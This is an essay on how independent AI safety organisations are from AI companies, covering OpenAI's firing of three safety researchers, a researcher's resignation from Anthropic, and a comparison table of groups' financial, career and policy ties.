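In October 2026 OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, and their joint letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing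 it.

Both accounts could be partly right, since an employee who helps an outside investigator is doing safety work and handling secrets at the same time. OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled, so outsiders can't tell whether the policy was reasonable or fairly applied. Either way, the firings may make other employees more careful about what they tell METR, and an evaluator can't prevent that by refusing donations.

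### The resignation at Anthropic

Anthropic's most public conflict of this kind began on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned. Coxon had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were gambling with people's lives by racing to build superintelligence. He wanted a pause. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under so much competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake.

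Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested. He still had shares in OpenAI, which a pause would probably make less valuable, so he was arguing against his financial interest. But he had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He was worried about what competitive pressure would do later.

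Anthropic hardly defended itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on making AI follow human intentions, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. According to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, Amodei wrote that he agreed with Coxon "much more than" he disagreed with him. Days later, Amodei published his essay on slowing down.

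ABC News reported that Anthropic and OpenAI saw the resignation as a chance to present themselves as cautious market leaders before going public. A sceptic could conclude that criticism from employees now helps the companies. I doubt Anthropic wanted this criticism, since few companies about to sell shares would want an employee to call them irresponsible. But Anthropic's response shows how a company can benefit from a critic's honesty while rejecting the main demand. Coxon thought private companies should not be making this decision alone, and Anthropic kept developing its models.

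### Money, careers and positions

A safety group can be independent of AI companies in at least three ways. It is financially independent if neither it nor its staff would lose income when an AI company did badly. Its staff are professionally independent if they could criticise a company without upsetting former colleagues or a likely future employer. Its positions are independent if it asks for things that the companies oppose.

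| Group | Money | Careers | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy staff | Dependent, through salaries and shares | Dependent | Tied to Anthropic, though often opposed to other companies |
| METR | Mostly independent, since it refuses money from AI companies and their executives | Weak, because it works closely with the companies and its founder came from OpenAI | Mixed. It publishes unwelcome findings but does not campaign for a halt |
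| Center for AI Safety | Mixed, with a large grant from Anthropic investors' philanthropy | Mixed, since its director has advised Musk's AI company | Opposed OpenAI, Google and Meta over SB 1047 |
| Future of Life Institute | Mixed. Its largest gift came from a cryptocurrency founder, but its co-founder Tallinn invested in Anthropic | Mostly independent; its president, Tegmark, is a university professor | Wants a ban on developing superintelligence |
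| PauseAI | Mostly independent of the companies and the largest safety funder | Mostly independent, with many volunteers | Wants a halt |

A group can do well on one test of independence and badly on another, because its money, friendships and opinions often come from different sources. Tallinn had money in Anthropic when he signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause that would have delayed Anthropic's work too. The institute he co-founded therefore has a financial tie to Anthropic through him, but the policies it advocates would badly damage the company.

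METR has nearly the opposite problem. It has strict rules about donations, but it grew out of a research centre founded by Christiano, who had shared a house with Amodei and Karnofsky. In *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Olson (2026) reported that industry sceptics cite many financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic as a reason competitors could not accept METR as an evaluator. Many safety groups also employ former staff of the leading companies and use their models for free. Some of this is hard to avoid, because the people best able to test a leading model have often helped to build one, and testers who pay full price for every experiment will run fewer of them.

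The test of position needs the most care, because a group can agree with a company without depending on it. A researcher who concludes from the evidence that testing is enough would agree with Anthropic whether or not anyone paid for the study. An independent group can also be wrong. PauseAI looks like the most independent group in the table, but its proposal could still be impractical or harmful.

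### Why Anthropic is a separate case

Open Philanthropy's formal tie to OpenAI was a grant that gave it influence but no shares, and Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. Since then, safety groups and OpenAI have fought over legislation and in court. It is therefore hard to argue that these groups serve OpenAI.

None of this shows that these advocates are independent of Anthropic, which benefits when its main competitor looks reckless. A safety group that attacks OpenAI may please its donors and hurt a competitor of a company they have invested in. The ties to Anthropic include investments, a marriage, jobs and the prospect of billions in donations. In *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) objected to effective altruists at the company becoming so rich.

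Safety advocates have sometimes criticised Anthropic too. In 2024, members of the safety community pressed it about its own non-disparagement agreements. One of its founders acknowledged that the company had used such agreements in some cases, said they conflicted with its mission and promised to remove them.

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has made the more serious accusation that Coefficient will not fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests", as Transformer reported. If she is right, donors with ties to Anthropic are weakening its fiercest critics by giving their money to others. But a funder may also turn down PauseAI because it thinks a halt is impossible or protests are ineffective, and outsiders cannot tell from the rejection alone which reason applies. Evidence that Coefficient funded equally radical groups only if they did not target Anthropic would support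 Elmore's explanation.

### Shared beliefs and costly conflicts

The critics' best remaining argument is that safety advocates and Anthropic's leaders may share the same mistakes, even if nobody is corrupt. People who lived together, read the same essays and gave to the same charities are likely to reach similar conclusions, and some of them now run Anthropic while others fund or staff the groups that monitor it. A rule against donations won't correct a shared mistake, such as trusting Anthropic's intentions too much. Coefficient has conceded that it provides a large share of the money for AI safety, and has asked other funders to correct its "blind spots", according to Transformer. New donors who earned their fortunes at Anthropic might have the same blind spots.

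However, open conflict over a binding law is hard to fake. A nonprofit secretly helping OpenAI could easily issue vague warnings about extinction, but it would not answer a subpoena from OpenAI's lawyers or spend a year promoting a bill that OpenAI was trying to defeat. The sponsors of SB 1047 could not count on losing, and the bill would have imposed real duties if Governor Newsom had signed it.

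This argument is much stronger for OpenAI, Google and Meta than for Anthropic. Anthropic eventually supported, at least cautiously, most of the state bills that safety groups wanted, so those groups have had few occasions to fight the company over a bill. A better test of their independence would be a law that Anthropic strongly opposed while its employees were deciding which nonprofits to fund.
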